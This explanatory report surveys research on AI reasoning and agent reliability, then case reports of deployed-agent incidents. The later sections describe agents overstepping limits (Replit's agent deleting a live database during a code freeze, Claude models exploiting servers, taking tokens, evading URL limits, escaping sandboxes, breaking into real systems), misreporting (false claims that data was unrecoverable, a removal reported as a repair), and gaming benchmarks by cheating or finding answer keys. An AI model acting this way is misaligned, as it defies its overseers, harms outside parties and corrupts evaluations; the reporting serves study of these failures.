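Another weakness of yes/no tests is that a model can be right by habit. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by also asking for evidence. Each problem is a list of statements, and each statement offers two alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The model has to say whether all the statements can hold at once and, if they can, mark everything mentioned as true or false. A program then checks those values.

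A contradictory list can be very short:

- Anna comes or Ben comes.
- Anna stays home or Ben comes.
- Ben stays home or Carl comes.
- Ben stays home or Carl stays home.

If Ben stayed home, the first statement would require Anna to come and the second would require her to stay home. So Ben must come, but then the last two statements require Carl both to come and to stay home. In general, each statement means that if one alternative fails, the other must hold. A program follows these implications until it finds a claim that implies its opposite and is also implied by that opposite. Computers can do this for many thousands of statements in well under a second.

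Es-sebbani and colleagues tested seven open models on 60 prompts per setting. In one family of 50-statement problems, all of them solvable, GPT-OSS-120B always answered correctly that the statements could all hold, but it produced valid values in only 8.3% of cases. A program that always answered yes would also have scored 100% on the yes-or-no question. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct came close to always answering yes, even doing so for 88.3% of the contradictory lists.

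Contradictions were harder to recognise, because a model that answers yes by default gets them wrong. Qwen3-Next-80B, the best of the seven, recognised every contradiction in lists of 5 statements and 77% in lists of 100. GPT-OSS-120B's rate fell from 92% to 40%. Some of the other models' failures had a different cause. Phi4-reasoning-plus, for example, often exceeded the length limit, which the scoring counted as a wrong answer.

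GPT-4.1's accuracy had fallen sharply when Jiang and Zhai changed the preposition, but simple vocabulary changes, such as replacing teams with doors or lamps, made little difference to these models as long as each statement followed a fixed pattern. When another language model rewrote each statement as a short passage from a detective, spy or heist story, accuracy fell by about 25 points. Es-sebbani and colleagues had a language model check each passage and regenerate the faulty ones, but if 1% of the passages still misstated their statement, about 40% of the 50-statement problems would contain at least one mistake. Some of the 25-point drop may therefore be due to errors in the passages.

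Dong, Liò and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure*, tested GPT-5 on syllogisms and scored its decisions and explanations separately. A syllogism is a three-line argument. Each line says that all, some or none of one group belong to another, or that some do not, which gives 256 combinations. GPT-5 had to decide whether the three lines could all be true and, if so, draw the groups as overlapping circles. For example, "All Greeks are human, all humans are mortal, some Greeks are not mortal" cannot all be true. GPT-5 saw every combination four times: in ordinary words, odd word pairs, single letters and long random strings.

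GPT-5 made the right decision in 1,017 of the 1,024 cases (99.3%), and in all 256 with random strings. A program that always answered "possible" would score 91%, because only 24 of the 256 combinations are contradictory. GPT-5's score is also well above the roughly 75% that Dong and colleagues cite from a 2024 study of earlier models. But the circles were wrong in 77 of the 1,017 cases. In all seven cases where GPT-5 decided wrongly, its explanation was right.

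Dong and colleagues take this as a sign of ultimate unreliability. They also write that GPT-5 was not significantly better than the small GPT-5-nano at avoiding wrong explanations for right decisions. That is roughly true for word pairs and random strings, but with ordinary words GPT-5-nano had 90 such cases and GPT-5 had 16. Drawing circles is also a separate task from deciding, so a wrong drawing doesn't prove that GPT-5 decided for a bad reason. But a supervisor can't use a wrong explanation to check the decision, which is often why people ask for one.

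Their alternative, the Sphere Neural Network, moves circles around on a sphere until they fit the statements or the attempt fails. It classified all 256 combinations correctly, but it took about a minute on average to confirm a valid syllogism. It handles only syllogisms and a few similar forms, so in practice it is closer to a specialised solver than to a general-purpose model like GPT-5.

### When puzzles get too big

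The best-known experiment of this kind appears in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles of increasing size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Utsho and colleagues recount that the models also wrote shorter chains of thought near that point, although they were well short of their output limit. Putting the solution method into the prompt barely helped. Many readers concluded that reasoning models do not really reason.

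Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He first objected that the scoring didn't separate failures of reasoning from limits on output length. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and a model can't list them all if its output limit is too low. He also objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without anyone being left among strangers while their partner is away. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple's team still counted it as a failure when models didn't solve it. Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they wrote it correctly.

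The objection about unsolvable puzzles is clearly right, and it invalidates the results on the larger river crossings. The objection about output limits explains less than it seems to, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing with ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, or perhaps 10,000 tokens out of an allowance of 64,000. The programs are the most informative part of the reply. To move a stack of disks, one moves all but the largest out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top. Models that could turn this into code evidently knew the method but couldn't carry it out by hand for a thousand moves, and a small chance of error on each move is enough to explain that.

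Utsho and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with nine puzzles and newer models, again without tools. The puzzles had up to six levels of difficulty, and average success fell most steeply between the third and fourth. GPT-5 Pro was the exception, passing about 80% of its tests overall. It solved problems similar to those of Es-sebbani and colleagues at all six levels, while most other models failed from the third level on. However, it failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level, where Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube, but it failed at early levels of several other puzzles. No model got past the first level of Sudoku.

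This unevenness is evidence against a general reasoning procedure, because a model that could reliably search and keep track of a position should be able to do so in more than one puzzle. But Utsho and colleagues don't state how many puzzles each model attempted at each level, so a result such as the single hardest cube may rest on very few runs. They also kept the same length limit at every level. They recorded a "collapse" whenever an answer was incomplete or their program could not read it, which happened in nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's runs. Those collapses may include both bad reasoning and formatting errors such as a missing bracket.

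### No procedure, or not enough room?

These results may mean that the models have no general procedure for logic, only patterns that work for problems of familiar size and phrasing. Or the models may have a workable procedure but run out of room to write, or lose track of a long text. More computing time would fix only the second problem.

Considerable evidence supports the second reading. Jiang and Zhai let Qwen3.5-27B think for up to 24,000 tokens. Its finished answers were right 100% of the time on the original versions and 99.6% of the time on the reworded ones. Counting unfinished answers as wrong lowers those figures to 87.0% and 79.1%, so almost every failure was an unfinished answer. GPT-5.4 also improved with more reasoning, from 77.1% at no effort to 99.9% at high effort.

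The token limit doesn't explain GPT-5.4's errors with 2,048 people, though, because none of its answers reached it. At high effort, the model used more tokens on the reworded versions (about 16,600 on average) than on the originals (about 15,100), which it mostly got right. It may still have lost track of the text. At low effort, it used only about 900 tokens on the reworded versions, compared with 3,600 on the originals, and got both versions wrong in 65 of the 200 pairs. In those low-effort runs, it could have used more tokens but didn't, much like the models in Apple's experiment.

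Training experiments provide part of the evidence that models lack the necessary procedures. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B with worked answers on six other relations, such as arrival order and seniority, until it scored 100% on them. Its score on "in front of" and "behind" then rose only from 55.6% to 56.4%, so it had learned the six vocabularies without learning the rule they share. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers, raised the score to 81.2%. Even then, the model's answers to the two versions of the longest lines agreed no more often than chance.

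Es-sebbani and colleagues found something similar when they took 50 statements and added a copy of them with different names. The copy needs no new reasoning, but the models did about as badly as with 100 different statements, and their written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a standard solver wouldn't detect the repetition either, though it would do the work twice without making mistakes.

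Evidence from inside one model suggests that both readings can be true of it. On short lines, Qwen3.5-9B answered yes almost every time, yet Jiang and Zhai could recover the correct answer from its internal activity with a simple statistical classifier, so the information was present but not used in the response. On longer lines, the answer became harder to recover. At one layer, the classifier's score for reworded versions fell from 0.98 with 16 people to 0.54 with 256, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The information could still have been elsewhere in the network, or in a form that the classifier couldn't detect.

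Settling the question would take a test that requires long chains of inference, has no shortcut, and allows plenty of reasoning. Jiang and Zhai came close with a second set of problems, made of rules such as "if a and b, then c" about nonsense words. In the problems where the goal doesn't follow, one link is missing somewhere in the chain, so checking the last rule isn't enough. GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 90% of pairs with 4 rules and in 36% with 32, compared with 25% for random guessing. With 32 rules, all eight models scored within four percentage points of chance on the original versions. But none of the eight used extended reasoning, and GPT-5.4 at high effort was not among them.

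For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the cause of these errors may matter less than the lack of warning. More effort clearly extends the range in which GPT-5.4 is reliable, and newer models, which these experiments did not include, have probably extended it further. But an answer from beyond that range is still a plain yes or no that looks the same as one from within it. It also lacks the kind of check that lets AI systems prove open conjectures despite such errors.

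### Adding a checker or a solver

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) measured how much a rule checker helps models solve puzzles. The benchmark has 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku. In a single attempt, GPT-5.2 solved 0.33% of them without reasoning and 27.0% at its highest reasoning effort. Waugh then let models make one move at a time and use a program to check whether the position broke a rule, and if so, which one and where. On the 84 puzzles that GPT-5.2 attempted both ways at its highest effort, its success rate rose from 20.2% to 56.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking rose from 0% to 30% on a set of 30 puzzles.

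Even with the checker, GPT-5.2 without reasoning solved none of the 30 puzzles, since a player who knows that a move is wrong doesn't necessarily know which move is right. A position can obey every rule and still make the puzzle unsolvable. The models also got more time along with the checker. Half of all attempts took at least 29 turns, and the longest took more than 14 hours, so Waugh's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra work.

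A solver goes further, because it finds the answer itself. Waugh used one to confirm that each puzzle, including those no model could solve, has exactly one solution. A model with access to a solver doesn't need to search. It has to translate the problem into constraints, run the solver and report the result. For Jiang and Zhai's problems about lines of people, a short ordinary program would be enough, since every sentence follows one of two patterns.

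The errors then move into the translation. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, give the example of a factory that packs exactly 50 widgets into boxes of four and six, and ask in how many ways it can do so. If x and y are the numbers of boxes, the constraints are

*4x + 6y = 50, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0,*

and a solver finds four solutions: 2 and 7, 5 and 5, 8 and 3, and 11 and 1. If the model leaves out the condition that x can't be negative, the solver will also accept nine boxes of six and minus one box of four, which a person would notice. If the model writes 48 instead of 50, the solver will correctly report five ways. Nothing about that answer looks wrong.

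Sun and Meel therefore train models to translate faithfully as well as to answer correctly. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses slightly more than a point, so guessing between yes and no loses points on average. The model earns another point if its constraints are equivalent to the true ones, meaning that no case satisfies one set but not the other. The solver Z3 checks this by searching for such a case.

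This test is exact, but it works only because Sun and Meel already have the formulas that the training puzzles come from. A company that asks its own question in plain English has no correct formula to compare with, and if it had one, it would have little need for the model. Es-sebbani and colleagues' models also lost their 25 points on plain English, with its asides and indirect phrasing.

The company also has to make sure that the solver ran. On the hardest problems in Zhao and colleagues' tests, models such as o3-mini often made up solver calls and their results. The software around the model can easily prevent this by taking the result directly from the solver rather than from the model.

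## Measurements of AI agents over repeated runs

An agent may handle a refund request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, although nothing about the request has changed. Researchers can only see this if they run the same task several times. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run, independently of the others, then over k runs

*it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and every time with probability pᵏ.*

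Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight independent runs, but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the two figures are 99.6% and 0.4%. A high pass@k is enough for proof search, where a checker discards the failed attempts, but an airline needs a high pass^k because each run serves a different customer.

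Both invoice programs are right 90% of the time. The one that fails only on foreign invoices scores 90% on both pass@8 and pass^8, while the one that fails at random scores nearly 100% on pass@8 and 43% on pass^8. The gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore shows how much of a system's failure is due to chance.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University published their study of agent reliability at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. A program checks the agent's short answers against the correct ones. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, where it talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings and pay refunds. It succeeds if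 the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

Each agent attempted every task five times, with sampling turned off where the model allowed it. The team then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with faults in the agent's tools, and with changed data formats, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the transcripts and looked for broken rules. From all this, the team calculated twelve scores in four dimensions, of which these are the main ones:

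| Dimension | What it covers | Score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | same result each time | average of (2p − 1)² |
| Consistency | same actions, same cost | falls as runs differ more |
| Robustness | tool faults, new formats, rewording | accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | stated confidence c against result y (1 or 0) | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
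| Safety | broken rules | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity |

The first formula, which gave the erratic invoice program 0.64, gives 0 at p = 0.5. Its score is 1 minus twice the probability that two runs of the same task end differently. That probability is 2p(1 − p), or 18% at p = 0.9.

Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. An agent that solves 70 of 100 tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate, but its ratings don't show which 30 tasks it failed. Another agent reports 95% after each success and 90% after each failure. It is overconfident, but its discrimination is perfect, and a company could send every task rated below 92% to a clerk. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of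 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### What the agents did

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores of all fifteen agents, ranked by overall reliability, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Four of them show the range:

| Rank | Accuracy | Reliability | Same result | Discrimination | Rewording | Tool faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
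| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Accuracy varies far more between agents than reliability does. The agent in fifteenth place gives the same result so often mainly because it usually fails. Accuracy also changed more over time. It climbed steadily over the 24 months, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

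Rewording the instructions hurt all fifteen agents more than tool faults did. On average, an agent lost about 14% of its successes when the instructions changed and about 3% when its tools failed. The fault test was rather mild, though. Rabanser and colleagues injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode, the testing software then retries up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases, so the agent would see an error in only about 2% of its calls.

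The rewording test has flaws too. GPT-4o wrote the new versions in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations, so the test mixes rewording with sloppy typing. In one published example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, but a reworded version names Paris, which makes the task easier.

In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern on three other benchmarks. Their agents coped with reworded prompts but failed when the task's environment changed. But these changes were larger than a new date format. In one, the agent had to fetch the description of a software bug from an issue tracker instead of being given it. In another, the researchers renamed variables and functions throughout the code. Together, the two studies suggest that the size of a change matters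 more than whether it affects the instructions or the environment, and that a high robustness score applies only to the changes tested.

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Claude models, but discrimination has not kept up. The most accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.54 on discrimination, the same as an agent that solved only 27.9% of its tasks. On τ-bench, discrimination has improved somewhat, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that were even modestly useful for identifying failures. On GAIA, discrimination has stagnated, and in some of the newest models it has worsened. A model with good calibration but poor discrimination may correctly estimate that it fails one time in five, but a supervisor still has to check every task because the ratings don't show which ones failed.

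### Why safety stays out of the average

Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was still a wrong amount of money, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid. Severe violations were rare.

The agent ranked second in the tracker broke at least one rule in about 6% of its tasks, and the average severity was just over half the maximum. The formula turns this into a safety score of 0.97. Averaging safety with the other dimensions would have raised the agent's overall score from 0.86 to 0.89, despite these violations. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a separate hard requirement. They also acknowledge that a language model's judgements about violations may be unreliable.

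### Corrections to the study

Four readers independently reported a mistake in the consistency formula in the team's preprint. The formula divided one estimate of the variation between runs by another, and the result was above 1 unless all five runs agreed. When it was above 1, the software set the task's score to 0. A task with four successes out of five therefore got the same score as one with three, and the overall score was the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. An agent with p = 0.9 would have scored 0.59.

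The corrected formula has a smaller problem. Five runs give only a rough estimate of p, which makes the published values somewhat too high. An agent with p = 0.5 may well succeed in four runs out of five by luck and look fairly consistent. On average it would score 0.2 instead of 0, and an agent with p = 0.9 would score 0.71 instead of 0.64.

More seriously, some agents could find the answers to GAIA. Princeton describes three routes: a file in a folder that the agent could open contained the right answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosts a copy of the answers. The team closed all three and added a software component whose absence had made the agents fail every task with a spreadsheet. The trend stayed the same after the team made these fixes and added newer models.

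Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look less reliable than they are. Nearly all agents had lower predictability and safety scores on the full set of 50 airline tasks than on the 26 clean ones. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident.

### Does reliability really lag?

One objection is that accuracy and reliability have different scales. An agent that solves one task in six still scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves it little room to improve. It is fairer to compare how far each agent is from a perfect score on each measure. Between the least and the most accurate agent in the tracker, the share of failed tasks falls from 83.3% to 20.0%, a drop of 76%. The shortfall in reliability falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15, so reliability still lags, but by much less than the raw figures suggest.

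Critics could also question the weights, since the team counted three dimensions equally. For this pair of agents, the weights don't affect the conclusion. The shortfall falls by 18% for consistency, 67% for predictability and roughly 60% for robustness, so no weighting of the three could reach 76%. This comparison also deals with the ceiling effect in robustness, where most agents score above 0.9 and can't rise much further. If the top-ranked agent replaced the most accurate one, predictability alone would improve slightly more than accuracy.

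That exception is less impressive than it looks because the predictability score partly measures accuracy. An agent that always claims to be 100% sure gets a score exactly equal to its success rate. If it becomes more accurate, its predictability score rises, even though its confidence ratings are still useless. Some of the measured gain in reliability is therefore just a gain in accuracy, which strengthens the team's conclusion.

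Variety between runs is less clearly a fault. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. A programmer may not care whether an agent writes the tests before or after the code, but switching between the two lowers the agent's consistency score. The team concedes that users can leave out such measures and that a brainstorming tool should vary. Variety in results can be useful too. When a checker rejects bad attempts, an agent that fails at random will eventually succeed, unlike one that always makes the same mistake. But if an airline pays out whatever its agent decides, the same variety means that two customers with identical claims can get different answers.

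Reliability might also stop being a separate question from accuracy if agents become accurate enough, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. In *New Paper*, their blog post on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that this would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy in high-stakes autonomous use, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they don't expect perfect reliability within three years, even though a straight line through their data would reach it by then.

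Their study doesn't include the strongest current models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including those two, on work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, but the test doesn't show whether they fell short because they were inconsistent or because they lacked the ability.

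### Task horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures how success declines as tasks get longer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it usually runs each agent six times on every task, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the success rates. In its simplest form, the curve is

*S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),*

where t is the time that a human expert needs, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls around that length. The 80% horizon is then h × 4^(−1/β), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β.

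*tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported that METR's time horizons for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18, well below the 0.32 that Ord's constant-hazard model predicts. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.07. METR corrected a calculation error in March and now puts the 50% horizon at about 12 hours. Users who need an 80% success rate can therefore give these agents only much shorter tasks than the 50% horizons suggest.

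A low ratio doesn't show that an agent is erratic. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs would have succeeded on only one task in 64. Much of GPT-5's failure therefore comes from particular tasks that it can't do. Likewise, an agent with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes won't necessarily succeed four times out of five on each 25-minute task.

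The ratio also depends on how well human time measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length for longer tasks. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in ability can move the horizon by many minutes. Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may therefore come from using human time as the scale.

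The most recent horizon estimates are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because METR has few long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. According to Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, which raised the highest 50% horizon to about sixteen hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take that long. In June, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the estimate as 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

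The times humans take to complete the tasks add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, also reports fast progress that is getting harder to measure.

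Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice, especially at 80% success. The two sources measure different things, since METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them. OpenAI's figures are probably the better guide for a company that wants to know how long a task it can hand over.

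METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. Marcus objects that nobody has the data to confirm this, and that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether an agent can work dependably. Both may be right, because his objection is about the level of reliability and METR's argument is only about its growth.

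### Failures that repeated runs don't reveal

Five runs of 26 airline tasks make 130 conversations. If an agent made no catastrophic errors in any of them, the 3/n rule would still put the upper bound on its error rate at 2.3%, or 230 such errors per 10,000 customers. The actual upper bound is higher, because runs of the same task resemble each other more than runs of different tasks do. More repetitions would measure chance errors on those 26 tasks more precisely, but they would not reveal errors that occur only on other tasks.

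Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues decided against this definition because nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and requests that an agent will meet. Their tests left out ordinary changes such as a reorganised database or a new version of a tool. METR's tasks have similar gaps. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that none involve other autonomous agents, and that few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource.

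Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures would have given early warning of several real incidents, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. However, they matched the measures to the incidents afterwards, and agents did not have access to a company's production database in either GAIA or τ-bench.

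## Records from high-stakes and autonomous deployment

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database. One good case report like this is enough to establish that a failure happens and, if the operator kept logs, usually how. But we can't calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents unless someone also counted the uses, and a longer list may only mean that a company searched harder or published more.

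Case reports are more useful for finding causes. An agent may misjudge its situation, ignore a rule, or follow an incomplete instruction. The software around it may also give it excessive permissions, which play some part in nearly every incident because a blocked action does no damage.

### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent and described his progress on social media. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent could not change anything without his permission. The agent still ran commands that wiped a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

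The agent's main fault was ignoring a clear rule, but the rule existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent had permission to change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. This separation protects the live data whether or not the agent obeys instructions. The agent's false claim that the data couldn't be restored was a separate error that could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it.

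When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. Many news reports repeated this, but a language model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text, so the agent's answer is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

### Claude on real websites

The most detailed case reports of 2026 come from AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models running commands on someone else's server, submitting real forms, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around a limit in their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

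Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. The model found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw in it, and ran commands on the server to finish the calculation. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser and used them to query the map's server directly.

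Several models also used free link-shortening services. Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its tools accept, partly to block attacks that hide commands in a long address. A shortened link fits the limit but still leads to the long address. The limit worked as written, but like the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies, it didn't express what its programmers wanted.

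The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On the night of July 18, it was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. For a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect. The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

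The false tip was mainly the fault of the instructions. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that they prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but the model would have had to infer that. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

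Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days after the model sent it, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police, who had known nothing about it, called the delay unacceptable. The delay also shows why incident counts are probably too low. Nobody outside Anthropic had complained, and the company found the tip only by going through its own records.

In a different test, Haiku 4.5 had clear instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Stricter wording of the rule would not have helped, because the model had misjudged which click was the last one.

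### How often Claude worked around a restriction

Anthropic classifies most of the cases in its October report as "persistence", where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This share of reported cases doesn't measure how often Claude does this when it gets stuck.

In a separate test that comes closer to measuring a rate, Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain a program. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping, so a model that respected the sandbox had to give up on them. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November,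 in 3.1%.

That is a large improvement, but even a 3.1% rate would be high for an agent that often gets stuck. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because most tasks can be done without breaking out and most sandboxes are stronger. But Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

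Anthropic responded to the October cases by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It moved some tests offline, tightened its web tools and added automatic detection, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). The new measures blocked all the reported cases when Anthropic reran them. This check is necessary but weak, since the engineers already knew those cases when they built the measures. Anthropic is also revising its training so that models don't earn rewards for getting around restrictions. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reported that the White House announced that AI companies must notify those affected by such incidents and fix the problem.

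### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened during hacking exercises built by the same partner company. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

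So the operators had given the models a false premise and left out safeguards. The models could still have noticed that the premise was false, because there was evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret this evidence, which it calls biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Biased reasoning is a fault of inference, but a reckless model may understand its situation correctly and still take the harmful action.

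Anthropic found three of the four incidents in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that search had missed. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, used an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

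Most of the 481 million transcripts came from settings where the model had no chance to break into anything. A failure rate should compare the four failures only with runs in which a model was really connected to the internet and had a reason to attack something, and there may have been far fewer of those. The search also relied on a Claude model to recognise other Claude models' mistakes, so it may have missed mistakes that Claude models tend to share. METR has begun an independent investigation with access to Anthropic's transcripts and employees.

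### The dating company's missing preferences

All these cases except Replit's arose in the developer's own tests or internal work. In November 2026, Jake Kozloski, a paying customer who runs the dating company Keeper, accused Claude of secretly removing members' stated skin-tone preferences from the company's matching software. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reproduces his timeline, which an engineer compiled from work logs, chat messages and the history of the code.

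On October 20, according to the timeline, Keeper's head of machine learning told Claude to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later, one of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a protected trait and left it out, and another soon did the same with skin tone. Two days later, Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. A reviewing agent then recommended that a human decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway. Claude reported the change as a repair. About 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Some lost unrelated preferences too, because the code discarded whole entries such as "light skin and blue eyes".

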